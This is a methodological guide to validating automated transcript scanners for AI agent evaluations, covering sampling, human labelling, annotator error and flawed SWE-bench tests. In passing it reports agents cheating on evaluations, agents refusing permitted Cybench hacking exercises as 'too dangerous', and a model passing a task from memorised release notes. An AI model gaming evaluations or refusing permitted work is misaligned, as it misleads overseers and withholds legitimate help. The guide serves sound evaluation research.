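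Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to sample fewer unretrieved documents, because a smaller sample makes a perfect score more likely. A team that validates its own scanner has the same incentive, so a recall figure should come with its interval and the number of unflagged items labelled.

When a sample of n independent items contains no misses, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3/n. If the true rate is r, the probability of finding no misses is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. If none of the team's 180 unflagged transcripts had been harmful, the rate could still have been 3/180, or 1.7%, which would mean 29 missed replies and a recall of 86%. If the team had labelled only 30 and found none, the limit would be 10%, or 176 missed replies, and recall could be as low as 51%, although recall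 in the raw sample would be 100% in both cases.

### How many labels are enough

The uncertainty of a recall estimate from a random sample depends on how many reference positives the sample contains. For each number of positives, the table gives the 95% Wilson interval for a scanner that finds 80% of them, and the number of random transcripts needed to obtain that many positives if 2% of transcripts are positive.

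| Labelled positives | Interval for recall | Width in points | Random transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 45 | 500 |
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 34 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 22 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 16 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 11 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 8 | 20,000 |

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many labelled positives. The same intervals apply to a precision of 80% if the first column is read as the number of labelled flagged items. They don't apply to recall estimated from a stratified sample with unequal weights. The team's interval is 26 points wide despite its 99 labelled positives, because only nine come from the large unflagged stratum.

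How the team divides its 300 labels therefore matters as much as the total. *AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on detecting spoken keywords, uses a standard rule called Neyman allocation:

nⱼ = n · wⱼ√(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)) / Σ wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Here n is the total number of labels, wⱼ is a stratum's share of all items, and pⱼ is the expected share of positives in it. The rule gives more labels to strata that are large or mixed. For the harm scanner, the products are 0.12 × √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.052 for flagged transcripts and 0.88 × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.192 for unflagged ones, so the team should label 64 flagged and 236 unflagged transcripts. This split is the best one for estimating the overall share of harmful replies, and a simple random sample would need more than 500 labels to estimate it as accurately. A similar calculation for recall gives about 35 flagged and 265 unflagged. The team's 120 flagged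 transcripts mainly improved its estimate of precision.

The rule requires a guess at pⱼ, which a small pilot in each stratum can supply. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy"* recommends such pilots, with strata formed by dividing the classifier's scores into equally large groups. In its simulations on a set of online comments, the best designs saved up to half the labelling effort, while the worst were no better than random sampling. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, likewise assigns more human ratings to the kinds of output for which a language model predicts those ratings poorly.

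Some teams only need to show that a problem is uncommon. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners for four kinds of flaw, such as broken tools and leaked answers. They calculated how many transcripts an evaluator would have to check, without finding a flaw, to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more. By the rule of three, a reader who misses nothing needs 3/0.05 = 60 transcripts. Mohl and colleagues assume that people detect 80% of the flaws and scanners 50%, which raises the number to about 75 for people and 120 for scanners. They also assume that the transcripts are independent, but ten runs of one task are not, since one broken tool can affect all ten. Evaluators should therefore spread their labels over as many tasks as possible.

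These results don't give a general number of labels, and Dubois and colleagues list the right sample size as an open question. For their own refusal scanner they labelled 25% of the dataset, following an earlier METR report. A fixed percentage is a weak rule because uncertainty depends mainly on the number of labels. A quarter of 200 transcripts is 50, and a quarter of 20,000 is 5,000. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels, below which its software, evalstats, reports no statistics. The calculations need that many to work at all, but the table shows how little 15 positives reveal about recall. The team can decide on the widest interval it would accept, then calculate how many labels that requires. If labelling 180 unflagged transcripts gives a recall interval of 53% to 79%, labelling four times as many would narrow it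 to about 60% to 74%. For a subjective criterion, each transcript also needs several labels, so the same budget covers fewer transcripts.

### Finding rare behaviours

When a behaviour occurs in one transcript in 500, even a well-designed sample may contain too few cases to label. One remedy is to run a broad scanner first and have people read its hits. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes starting with deliberately "overzealous" reviewer models. Some flagged any internet search, and others flagged any successful solution that differed from the expected one. Staff read the hits, used them to refine the rubric, and stored their labels for later validation. The tool returned message numbers so staff could go straight to the relevant part of a long transcript. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system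 that followed. Three models rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported the detections with an average rating of at least 5.

This method finds many more positives per hour of reading, but nobody sees the cases that the broad scanner missed. CAISI acknowledges that its search may have false negatives. Recall calculated from the hits alone leaves out any missed cases, so true recall can only be the same or lower.

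Suppose the invented team's broad scanner flags 600 transcripts, including all 240 that the harm scanner flagged. The team labels 120 of the other 360 and finds 27 harmful replies, which suggests about 81 in all 360. Recall among the broad scanner's hits is then 180/(180 + 81), or 69%. The team also labels 60 of the 1,400 transcripts that the broad scanner didn't flag and finds nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 5% of the 1,400, or 70, could still be harmful, so overall recall could be as low as 180/331, or 54%. Labeling more of the 1,400 would now improve the estimate more than labeling more hits.

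The other remedy is to make positives artificially. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool developed at RAND that does this with real agent transcripts. One language model plans edits that would make a transcript violate the rubric, and another rewrites the chosen messages one at a time. A person then accepts, edits or rejects the result. In a test with 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, people had to correct 14 of the transcripts edited to contain violations. Dev and colleagues mainly blame the safety guardrails of the model that wrote the edits. Three of the four judges they tested each labelled 14 of the 16 finished cases correctly and the fourth labelled 11 correctly, a difference too small to rank them with confidence.

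Artificial cases can reveal that a scanner misses a behaviour before that behaviour occurs naturally. They don't measure how common the behaviour is, and recall on them may differ from recall on real cases, which can be subtler or take forms that nobody thought to write. They also have no sampling weight, because they don't represent any of the 2,000 transcripts. The team should report results on artificial cases separately and leave them out of its estimates of precision and recall.

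### Development and held-out sets

A team usually improves a scanner's instructions by reading its mistakes, adding a rule or an example, and running it again. After several rounds, the instructions fit the quirks of the labelled transcripts as well as the criterion, so the scanner scores higher on those transcripts than it would on new ones. To avoid this, the team can divide its labels into a development set, which it consults as often as it likes, and a held-out set, which it uses once, after it has finalized the instructions, model and threshold. Arawjo finds that tools for building language-model judges rarely keep the two sets separate.

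The development set can be a convenient mixture of difficult examples, broad-scanner hits and artificial cases. The team's pilot transcripts belong there too, since the team used them to write the rules. The held-out set must be a random or stratified sample with known weights, because the team will use it to calculate the published precision and recall.

Mohl and colleagues kept their development and test sets separate. They added artificial flaws to the development set because natural ones were scarce, but not to the test set. Reviewers graded 770 development transcripts, then 742 test transcripts after the researchers had frozen the scanners. Two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench, contributed to both sets, but no task appeared in both. Splitting by transcript would not have been enough, because different runs of the same task can contain the same flaw.

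If a team changes the scanner after a disappointing result on the held-out set, that set becomes development data, and the team needs a new sample for the next test. Dubois and colleagues reran their scanner on the same validation set after rewriting their definition of refusal. The second comparison could confirm that the change had the intended effect, but it was no longer an independent test. They also advise repeating the validation whenever the underlying model changes, since another model may apply the same instructions differently.

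### Validation sets in Inspect Scout

Inspect Scout can read these labels from its two-column validation file. In Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, part of the tool's documentation, the file starts with a header (the identifiers here are invented and shortened):

```
id,target
a81f,true
c27d,false
```

The user can edit this file directly or add labels while viewing a transcript or a scan result. The team would then run its scanner with the file attached:

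```
scout scan harm_scanner.py -T ./transcripts -V harm-test.csv
```

According to the changelog from Meridian Labs (2026), Scout added named splits such as "dev" and "test" on 18 January 2026 and labelling in the viewer on 11 February. Another January change applies to scanners that return several kinds of finding for each transcript. If such a scanner returns nothing for one kind, Scout now counts that as a negative, so a validation set can include transcripts without detections.

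Scout reports precision, recall, F1 and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity). Balanced accuracy keeps a large number of negatives from hiding poor recall, but it does not correct for unequal sampling. Without weights, the team's 300 labels would give a recall of 91% and a balanced accuracy of 88%, compared with 67% and 82% after weighting. To calculate the weighted figures, the team can export the results as a table with the scanner's value, the expected value and the split for each transcript, then add a column of weights.

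## Collecting human labels that can serve as a reference

The hypothetical team has drawn 300 transcripts to test its harm scanner and now needs a human label for each. The procedure is nearly the same for one annotator as for several. If there are several, they get the same instructions and work separately, and the team's only extra decisions are whom to invite and how to combine their answers.

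Poor human labels can make the test unreliable even if the team drew the sample perfectly. *In Validations We Trust?* (Song, Tolochko and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of this problem using Monte Carlo simulations, which generate many artificial datasets at random. Because the true answers in these datasets are known, the researchers could judge automated text-analysis methods against the truth as well as against imperfect human labels. The risk of a wrong conclusion about a method was substantially greater when nobody had properly ensured the quality of the human labels.

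*Whose truth is it anyway?* (2025) criticizes research on annotation error for assuming that each text has one correct interpretation and treating disagreement as unreliability. This objection is serious for a criterion like harm, on which careful annotators can differ, but has less force when an annotator has skipped half of the transcript or misread the question.

Readers of published research often cannot tell how carefully people labelled the data. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people evaluated long machine-generated texts. They looked for 20 details, such as the number of annotators and their instructions, and counted a detail as reported if the paper mentioned it at all. The median paper reported seven. About half included the guidelines, 22% described any quality-control procedure,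 and 6% described filtering out poor data. These figures don't show how many labels were bad, because some teams may have taken precautions without mentioning them. Researchers increasingly use human labels to check language-model judges, but Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used them this way.

### Writing the instructions

The annotator needs the criterion in writing, with examples on both sides of the line. The most useful examples are close to it, since nobody needs help with the obvious cases. The team's sheet for the harm criterion might look like this (the wording is invented):

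| Part of the sheet | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Does any message or file from the agent give usable help with injuring people, stealing or breaking into computers? |
| Material | Read the whole transcript, including tool calls and files. |
| Example of "yes" | The agent declines at first, then writes a working program that steals saved passwords. |
| Example of "no" | The agent explains in general terms how password theft works and how to prevent it. |
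| "Cannot tell" | Use this if the transcript breaks off or a file is missing. If the decision is merely difficult, choose an answer and tick "unsure". |
| Reason | Write one sentence and give the number of the message that decided it. |

Writing a reason for a label takes about a minute, but it later lets the team tell whether an annotator made a mistake or interpreted the rule differently. It also makes it harder to label a transcript without reading it.

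Asking annotators one question per label works better than asking for a single overall grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, participants gave each output one thumbs-up or thumbs-down covering all their criteria, and three of the nine found it difficult to keep them all in mind. *Taming our wild data*, a paper on analyzing spoken and written discourse, also recommends precise categories and smaller steps to make annotators more consistent.

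Without a "cannot tell" option, annotators have to guess when evidence is missing. But the option can distort agreement statistics. Conry-Murray and colleagues, who wrote guidelines for coding open-ended data in psychology, found in simulations that adding a category for missing data can inflate Cohen's kappa. In the team's second pilot, for example, two annotators agreed on 80 of 100 transcripts, with a kappa of 0.47. If the team added 50 transcripts that broke off before the agent replied, and both annotators marked all 50 "cannot tell", kappa would rise to 0.78, although the annotators would agree no better than before about what is harmful. The team should remove broken runs before labelling starts, report how often annotators chose "cannot tell", and also calculate kappa for only the items that both annotators answered yes or no.

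### Practice before the real labels

Mei and colleagues trained their annotators for three weeks. After a meeting about the instructions, the annotators independently labelled ten papers, compared their answers with those of the two lead authors, and discussed the differences one to one. The leads also clarified ambiguous definitions. The annotators then labelled five more papers as a test. The three of them matched the leads' agreed answers on 81% of the yes/no questions (kappa 0.51) and 69% of the questions with several options (kappa 0.52). This agreement is modest after three weeks of training, even though most questions were only about whether a paper mentioned something. The paper's model paragraph for reporting such a study mistakenly gives 73% and 0.54 for the yes/no questions.

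Repeating the practice until agreement looks good makes it more likely that the annotators pass by luck. If two annotators have a one-in-five chance of reaching the team's threshold by luck on any given practice set, their chance of reaching it at least once in four sets is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Conry-Murray and colleagues found that repeated testing inflates kappa too. *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* (Grimmer, King and Superti, 2015) shows that revising the coding rules until agreement passes an arbitrary threshold, then settling the remaining disagreements arbitrarily, can severely bias a study's results. The team can avoid inflated agreement by fixing the number of practice rounds in advance and reporting agreement on a fresh set, whether or not it reaches the threshold. To guard against biased results, it needs to keep the original labels, including the ones that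 disagree.

### The same rubric and the same material

A comparison between a person's labels and a grader's is hard to interpret if they used different criteria. This can happen when a developer notices that the scanner flags fictional crimes and adds "ignore fiction" to its prompt without telling the annotators. Every harmful story the annotators mark then counts as a false negative for the scanner, even though it followed its instructions. Dubois and colleagues recommend putting every definition and example in one self-contained rubric, and using the scanner's prompt only for the process, such as how to format the answer. Any change to what counts as a positive then goes into the rubric that annotators also use.

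Annotators also have to see the same material as the grader. Dubois and colleagues had their refusal scanner read whole transcripts because a model may refuse at first and comply later. An annotator who saw only the final answer would miss the earlier refusal.

The same mismatch could change the team's results for harm. With full transcripts, annotators confirmed harm in 90 of the 120 flagged transcripts and found it in nine of the 180 unflagged ones. If the harmful content in 18 of the 90 and four of the nine appears only in an earlier message, an annotator who reads only the final answers will mark those 22 transcripts harmless. The scanner's measured precision then falls from 75% to 60%, because 18 correct detections now count as false alarms. Its estimated recall rises from 67% to 75%, because four of its misses are no longer counted. The estimated number of harmful transcripts in the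 whole collection drops from 268 to 193.

Long transcripts are expensive to process, so a team may give its grader only the last ten messages. If the published claim is about whole transcripts, the annotators should still read everything, because failing to flag harm in message 4 is a miss even if the grader never received that message. The team can check the message number that the annotator recorded to find out whether the grader misclassified the text or never received it.

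### Hiding the grader's label

Dubois and colleagues recommend that annotators ideally see neither the scanner's output nor the result the researcher expects. If annotators see the scanner's label first, accepting it takes less effort than rejecting it. *Who Validates the Validators?* cites several studies in which people relied too much on AI systems.

A little of this is enough to make a scanner look much better. In the check of the team's first scanner, which labels whether a program runs, the annotator worked blind and agreed with the scanner on 86 of 100 transcripts. Imagine that the annotator had seen the scanner's labels and given way on half of the 14 disagreements, four of the false positives and three of the false negatives:

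| | Annotator works blind | Annotator sees the scanner's label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 86% | 93% |
| Precision | 87% | 94% |
| Recall | 90% | 95% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The scanner is identical in both columns. Every measure improved because the annotator accepted seven wrong labels.

Showing the label saves time. If a blind reading takes ten minutes and checking a proposed label takes six, the team saves almost seven hours on 100 transcripts. Using that time to label 67 more transcripts in the same way would narrow the confidence intervals, but they would still be centered on the wrong values because the new labels would have the same bias.

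Whether annotators should see the grader's output depends on what the labels are for. CAISI's staff, who searched evaluation logs for cheating, had to know what the tool had flagged before they could confirm it. Someone improving a scanner on the development set also needs to see its answers and explanations. But the held-out set is used to calculate the published precision and recall, so the annotator should label it without seeing the scanner's output.

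A team that wants to show labels anyway can test how strongly they influence its annotators. It puts wrong labels on 20 transcripts whose correct answers are undisputed and mixes these transcripts in with ordinary items. If an annotator accepts eight of the 20 wrong labels, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 22% to 61%, but even 22% is a good reason to hide the labels. The team should tell the annotator about the test afterwards and must keep the false labels out of the dataset.

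Hiding the scanner's label may not be enough, because scan results often include an explanation and cite the messages that led to the label. These citations help someone verify a detection, but they also draw the annotator's attention to the cited messages and away from anything the scanner missed. A team that wants blind labels in Inspect Scout should therefore add them from the transcript, not from the scan result. It should also mix the flagged and unflagged transcripts, because an annotator who receives all 120 flagged ones first will soon guess what they have in common.

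If the team wants to review disagreements, it should save the blind labels first. Reviewing only the disagreements raises the measured agreement, because nobody rechecks the items on which the annotator and the scanner made the same mistake. The team can reduce this problem by also reviewing a random set of agreements, and it should report agreement from before and after the review.

### Hiding the model and the expected result

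An annotator who knows which model wrote a reply may give a trusted model the benefit of the doubt. Suppose two models each produce 150 replies, of which 15 are clearly harmful and 20 are borderline. The annotator marks five of the borderline replies harmful for the trusted model and 15 for the other. Their harm rates would then be 13% and 20%, although the models behaved identically. A scanner that treats both models alike will also seem too strict with the trusted one.

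The team should therefore remove model names from the file names and metadata, and any mention of the developer from the replies. This won't always work, since a frequent user may recognize a model from its style. Showing the transcripts in random order also helps, because an annotator who reads one model's transcripts in a block can form a general opinion of that model. Random order also spreads fatigue and gradual changes in standards across the models. If the annotator reads model A in the morning and model B in the afternoon, and becomes stricter during the day, the change will look like a difference between the models.

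The expected result is hardest to hide from researchers who label their own data, because they know the hypothesis and usually want their scanner to do well. In Mei and colleagues' review, 13% of the papers that gave some information about their annotators used their own authors. Authors often know the criterion best, so excluding them means losing that knowledge. If the criterion is objective, they can label items in random order without seeing the scanner's answers, and ask a colleague who doesn't know the hypothesis to relabel a few dozen.

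### When reading changes the criterion

Because of criteria drift, even a careful annotator may apply a different criterion at item 200 than at item 1. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants graded five to ten outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this useful. Another regretted not grading first and thought the software should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Grading first did not prevent drift, however, since participants who did so still refined their criteria later.

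The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool. The researchers doubted that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting their standards to the outputs they saw. They compared this to teachers who change a marking scheme as they read more exams and then regrade the earlier ones. They suggested that regrading could make labels more accurate and consistent, but they did not test it.

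For a validation set, the team can let the criterion change during the pilot and on the development set, then freeze the rubric under a version number. Before starting on the held-out set, the team relabels the earlier items under the frozen version without looking at the old labels. The rubric only has to stay the same for one comparison and can be revised afterward.

A new kind of case may still turn up in the held-out set. For example, at transcript 200 the annotator might find harmful instructions that the agent has split across several innocent-looking files. The annotator can follow the frozen rubric and note the problem, or the team can issue a new version and recheck the earlier transcripts. If the new version widens the criterion, an earlier "no" can become a "yes", so the team must reread all the negatives, which make up about two thirds of this sample. Narrowing the criterion affects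 only the positives, and the recorded reasons may show which ones.

When a labelling rule changes, the human labels and the scanner both have to follow the new rule. Dubois and colleagues retested their scanner with a broader definition of refusal, but they don't say whether they relabelled the validation set first. If some of the old labels followed the narrower definition, the retest would have marked the scanner wrong for correctly applying the broader one.

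### Checking the annotators' work

Chrome for Developers suggests a relabelling check for a lone expert, but the check works for any annotator. The team repeats some items later in the sequence, far enough apart that the annotator is unlikely to remember them. If the annotator changes three of 30 answers, the reversal rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 26%. The repeats should include plenty of positive and borderline transcripts, because it is easy to label an obviously harmless one the same way twice. On an objective criterion, each reversal means at least one of the two labels is wrong.

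Items with known answers can catch a misunderstanding that the annotator applies consistently, which repeats miss. For the program scanner, the team can run some of the submitted programs and see whether the annotator's labels match the results. For harm, the team should use only transcripts on which everyone in the pilot agreed, such as working malware or an ordinary sorting program, because using a disputed transcript would penalize the annotator for having a different view. Like repeats, these items need to look like all the others, and the team's estimates exclude any that it added on purpose.

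A second reader can also check part of the work. In Mei and colleagues' study, a lead author checked a random 60% (105) of the papers that other annotators had labelled. Few teams can check that large a share, but a smaller random check is still worthwhile, especially in the first days, when the annotator can correct a misunderstanding before repeating it in many labels.

Annotators may also paste transcripts into a language model and copy its answer, which makes the reference label another machine label. If that model is also the one the scanner uses, the two will share many of their mistakes, and the scanner will look nearly perfect. Repeated items may not reveal the copying, and easy items with known answers won't either, because a good model can pass both tests.

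The team should look more closely when an annotator finishes a long transcript in less time than it takes to read, or when the written reasons are uniformly polished, restate the rubric without mentioning anything specific, or describe events that are not in the transcript. These signs don't prove that the annotator had a model do the labeling, since some people read quickly and others use a model only to tidy up their English. For stronger evidence, the team can run several common models on the same transcripts and check whether the annotator's mistakes match one model's much more closely than other annotators' mistakes do.

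Problems with labels are easier to prevent than to detect. The instructions should state whether annotators may use a language model and for what, and the pay should cover the time it takes to read a whole transcript. If the team still suspects a problem, it can go through a few transcripts with the annotator on a call and ask which message they based each answer on.

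## Checking an objective outcome with one annotator

For an objective criterion, a program is the preferred source of reference labels because it avoids the mistakes people make when their attention lapses. For example, a parser can check whether an output is valid JSON, a common text format for data. The team needs its one careful annotator only where no program can do the check.

### Running the code before asking a person

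The hypothetical team wants to know whether each submitted program finishes without an error within 60 seconds on the sample list. It can run each program in a clean environment, stop it if it is still running after 60 seconds, and record whether it finished and whether the system reported an error. The environment needs the agent's operating system, Python version and libraries, because a program that works in one environment can fail in another. Running every program three times would expose those whose results vary from run to run.

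If the team can rerun the code for all 2,000 transcripts, it should publish those results and drop the scanner. A scanner is useful where the team cannot rerun the code, perhaps because nobody saved the files or because the program calls a website that has since closed. The team may be able to rerun only some of the programs. Validating the scanner on those alone would skew the sample, since programs that depend on outside services may also be harder to judge from their transcripts. One annotator should therefore label the rest of the sample by reading the error messages and tool results.

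A second annotator then independently labels a random part of the sample, say 50 of 100 transcripts, and the two annotators settle any disagreement by checking the transcript.

### What slips do to measured agreement

Suppose a grader is right on a share *a* of the items, the annotator is wrong on a share *e*, and the mistakes are independent. On a yes/no label, the two agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, so the observed agreement is

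A = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.98 and e = 0.02, the observed agreement is 0.9604 + 0.0004, or about 0.961. The grader is wrong on 2% of items but appears to be wrong on 3.9%, and half of the disagreements are the annotator's mistakes. A perfect grader would score only 98% against this annotator. The table gives the observed agreement for other values of a and e.

| True accuracy of the grader | Annotator wrong on 1% | Annotator wrong on 2% | Annotator wrong on 5% |
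|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.2% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 98% | 97.0% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| 99.5% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 94.6% |

Solving the formula for *a* gives the grader's accuracy from the observed agreement:

a = (A − e) / (1 − 2e)

The team needs an estimate of *e*, which it can get from the second annotator's labels. If both annotators slip at the same rate and independently, they disagree on a share d = 2e(1 − e) of the items, so e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2. In the team's first pilot, slips caused two disagreements in 100 transcripts, so *e* is about 1%. The program scanner matched the reference labels on 86 of 100 transcripts, and correcting for slips raises its estimated accuracy only to 86.7%. With only two disagreements, the 95% interval for *d* is wide, from 0.6% to 7%, but even the upper end would put the scanner's accuracy at only 89%. Slips matter much more when a grader is nearly perfect,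 because they can then outnumber the grader's mistakes.

An annotator's mistakes also matter when positives are rare. For example, an objective feature might be present in 40 of 2,000 transcripts, and an annotator might get 2% of both the positives and the negatives wrong. The annotator would correctly mark about 39 of the real positives, but would also mark about 39 of the 1,960 negatives as positive. A perfect grader would find only the real positives, so its measured recall would be 50%. Real annotators may seldom mark a feature that isn't there, but the team can guard against this with little work by having someone recheck every transcript the annotator marked positive, whatever the grader's label.

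### Mistakes that the annotator and the grader share

The formula assumes that the annotator and the grader go wrong on different items, apart from the odd coincidence. That assumption fails if the same feature of a transcript misleads both. A program might print "Done" just before it crashes, and a hurried reader and a language model might both take "Done" as the outcome. If *c* is the share of items on which both are wrong, then

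A = a − e + 2c

Shared mistakes count as agreement, so they raise the grader's score. Once the annotator shares more than half of their mistakes with the grader, observed agreement is higher than the grader's true accuracy. Here is an invented case with 1,000 transcripts:

| | Grader right | Grader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator right | 940 | 20 |
| Annotator wrong | 10 | 30 |

The grader's accuracy is 95%, but it agrees with the annotator on 970 transcripts, or 97%. Correcting for the annotator's 4% error rate with the earlier formula moves the estimate further from the true accuracy, to 101%. An estimate above 100% suggests that the grader and the annotator make some of the same mistakes, although it can also arise by chance in a small sample.

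Many teams would now recheck the 30 disagreements. In this example, they find that the annotator was wrong on ten of them. Correcting those labels raises agreement to 98%, but the grader's accuracy is still 95%, because rechecking only the disagreements misses the 30 items that the grader and the annotator both got wrong.

The team can look for shared mistakes by rechecking a random 100 of the 970 agreements. This would turn up about three, which implies about 29 in all 970. Subtracting those 29 from the 980 gives an estimate of 95.1%. The recheck has to use a method that doesn't repeat the mistake. Running the program would work here, but someone reading quickly might stop at "Done" again.

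### Two checks that used one annotator

Dubois and colleagues ran such a check on a refusal scanner they built. They were testing agents on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. They ran each exercise ten times, for a total of 400 runs. Scores were unexpectedly low, and when they looked at some of the failures, they found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway.

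The scanner sorted each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it refuses persistently and never tries). Measured against the lone researcher's labels on 400 samples, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for whether a refusal occurred, and it chose the same category 99.0% of the time. That is about one mistake on whether a refusal occurred and four on the category.

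These are remarkably few disagreements. If the researcher had mislabelled 1% of the transcripts on the yes/no question, independently of the scanner, even a perfect scanner would have disagreed with about four of the labels. So either the researcher made almost no mistakes in 400 transcripts, or some of the researcher's mistakes matched the scanner's. It would help to know whether the researcher labelled without seeing the scanner's output, but the paper doesn't report this. Having a second annotator label 50 of the transcripts would have taken little extra work, and would have been particularly useful for the category, since "meaningful progress" takes some judgement.

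It is also unclear which model the scores are for, because the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model it validated but gives scores for Sonnet 4, a model from another company. This may be only a writing error, but a score for one model doesn't validate another. The paper also puts the validation set at 25% of the data, but 400 is nearly a third of the 1,247 transcripts in its database. Finally, the 0.998 score predates the wider definition of indirect refusal, and the paper gives no score for the revised scanner.

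In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used one annotator to check GPT-5's grading of factual answers. They were comparing methods for estimating how uncertain a language model is, so they needed to know which of its answers were correct. Their dataset has 539 questions of each of three types: those with one correct answer, those with several acceptable answers, and ambiguous questions that can't be answered without more information. For the first two types, GPT-5 compared the model's answers with stored correct answers. For ambiguous questions, it judged whether the model had asked for clarification or had answered anyway.

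The researchers sampled 50 answers for each model and question type, and one annotator labelled them using the same guidelines. The annotator agreed with GPT-5 on 98.0% of the single-answer questions, 99.3% of the questions with several answers and 100% of the ambiguous ones. The paper tests five models, which would give 250 answers of each type, but the percentages fit 150, which would be three models. If so, the annotator and GPT-5 disagreed three times on single-answer questions, once on questions with several answers and never on ambiguous ones.

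The perfect score is the least informative because, according to GPT-5's labels, the five models asked for clarification on only 23 of 2,695 ambiguous questions. A judge that always answered "did not ask" would have agreed with the annotator about 99% of the time, so the sample could hardly test whether GPT-5 recognises a request for clarification. The 98.0% agreement is better evidence because the three smallest models got about two thirds of the single-answer questions right, so a judge that called everything correct would have scored far lower. With three disagreements in 150, the 95% interval runs from 94% to 99%.

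One annotator was a sensible choice for single-answer questions, because the task is to compare a short answer with a stored one. But if the stored answer were wrong, both the annotator and GPT-5 would reject a correct answer, and the mistake would count as agreement. Goloburda and colleagues reduced this risk by first having graduate students check every question and answer with a web search. The students edited 67 of the 592 single-answer drafts and rejected another 28.

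### Choosing a threshold

Some graders return a confidence instead of a label, and the team has to decide how high it must be to count as a yes. Suppose the program scanner gives a probability *p* that the program runs. A miss is a working program that the scanner labels as failing, and costs M. A false alarm is a failing program that it labels as running, and costs F. Labelling a program "runs" then costs (1 − p)F on average, and labelling it "does not run" costs pM. The first is cheaper when

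p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 0.5 if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. It rises to 0.83 if a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss, and falls to 0.17 if a miss is five times as bad.

This rule needs calibrated confidences, meaning that about 80% of the programs given 0.8 really do run. Dubois and colleagues warn that language models may be poorly calibrated when asked how confident they are, and that their scores can cluster at a few values. A team can instead try several thresholds on its labelled development set and add up the costs. In this invented set of 200 programs, 120 run and 80 don't:

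| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost if equal | Cost if a false alarm counts five times | Cost if a miss counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 28 | 31 | 143 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 16 | 28 | 92 | 76 |
| 0.7 | 22 | 8 | 30 | 62 | 118 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 4 | 54 | 70 | 254 |

A team that sends every program labelled "runs" straight to a customer would pick a threshold of 0.7, because a broken program does more harm than a delayed one. If an engineer rewrites every program labelled as failing, and people soon notice any broken program labelled "runs", 0.3 is better. The counts have to reflect the mix of programs in the whole collection, so a team that used a stratified sample weights them before choosing a threshold. The team then fixes the threshold before measuring precision and recall on the held-out set.

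### When the tests are the problem

An annotator who checks whether a program passed its tests only has to read the result. But evaluators usually report the share of tests passed as the share of problems solved, which is accurate only if the tests correctly identify solved problems. The history of SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, shows how hard it is to write such tests.

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the project's code, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the agent cannot see. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The project's developers wrote the tests to accompany their own fix, not to judge every possible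 fix.

For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers separately rated how clear each problem was and how fair its tests were, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating. In one task, the problem was that a library ignored a certain setting. To pass, a patch had to produce a warning whose exact wording the project's developers had settled in a discussion that the agent never saw. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI released 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later said it was confident that only 5% to 10% of the 500 were flawed, partly because three people had checked each one.

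OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a much higher figure. The company had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the problem never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the problem didn't ask for. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

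OpenAI chose these tasks because models often failed them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Even if all the other tasks are sound, though, the 82 flawed ones are 16% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's range. The choice of tasks also made it hard to find tests that accept wrong patches, because these are more likely among the tasks that models pass.

A pass could also be misleading. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes. The label "passed" was correct in such cases, but it reflected what the model had seen in training as well as its skill.

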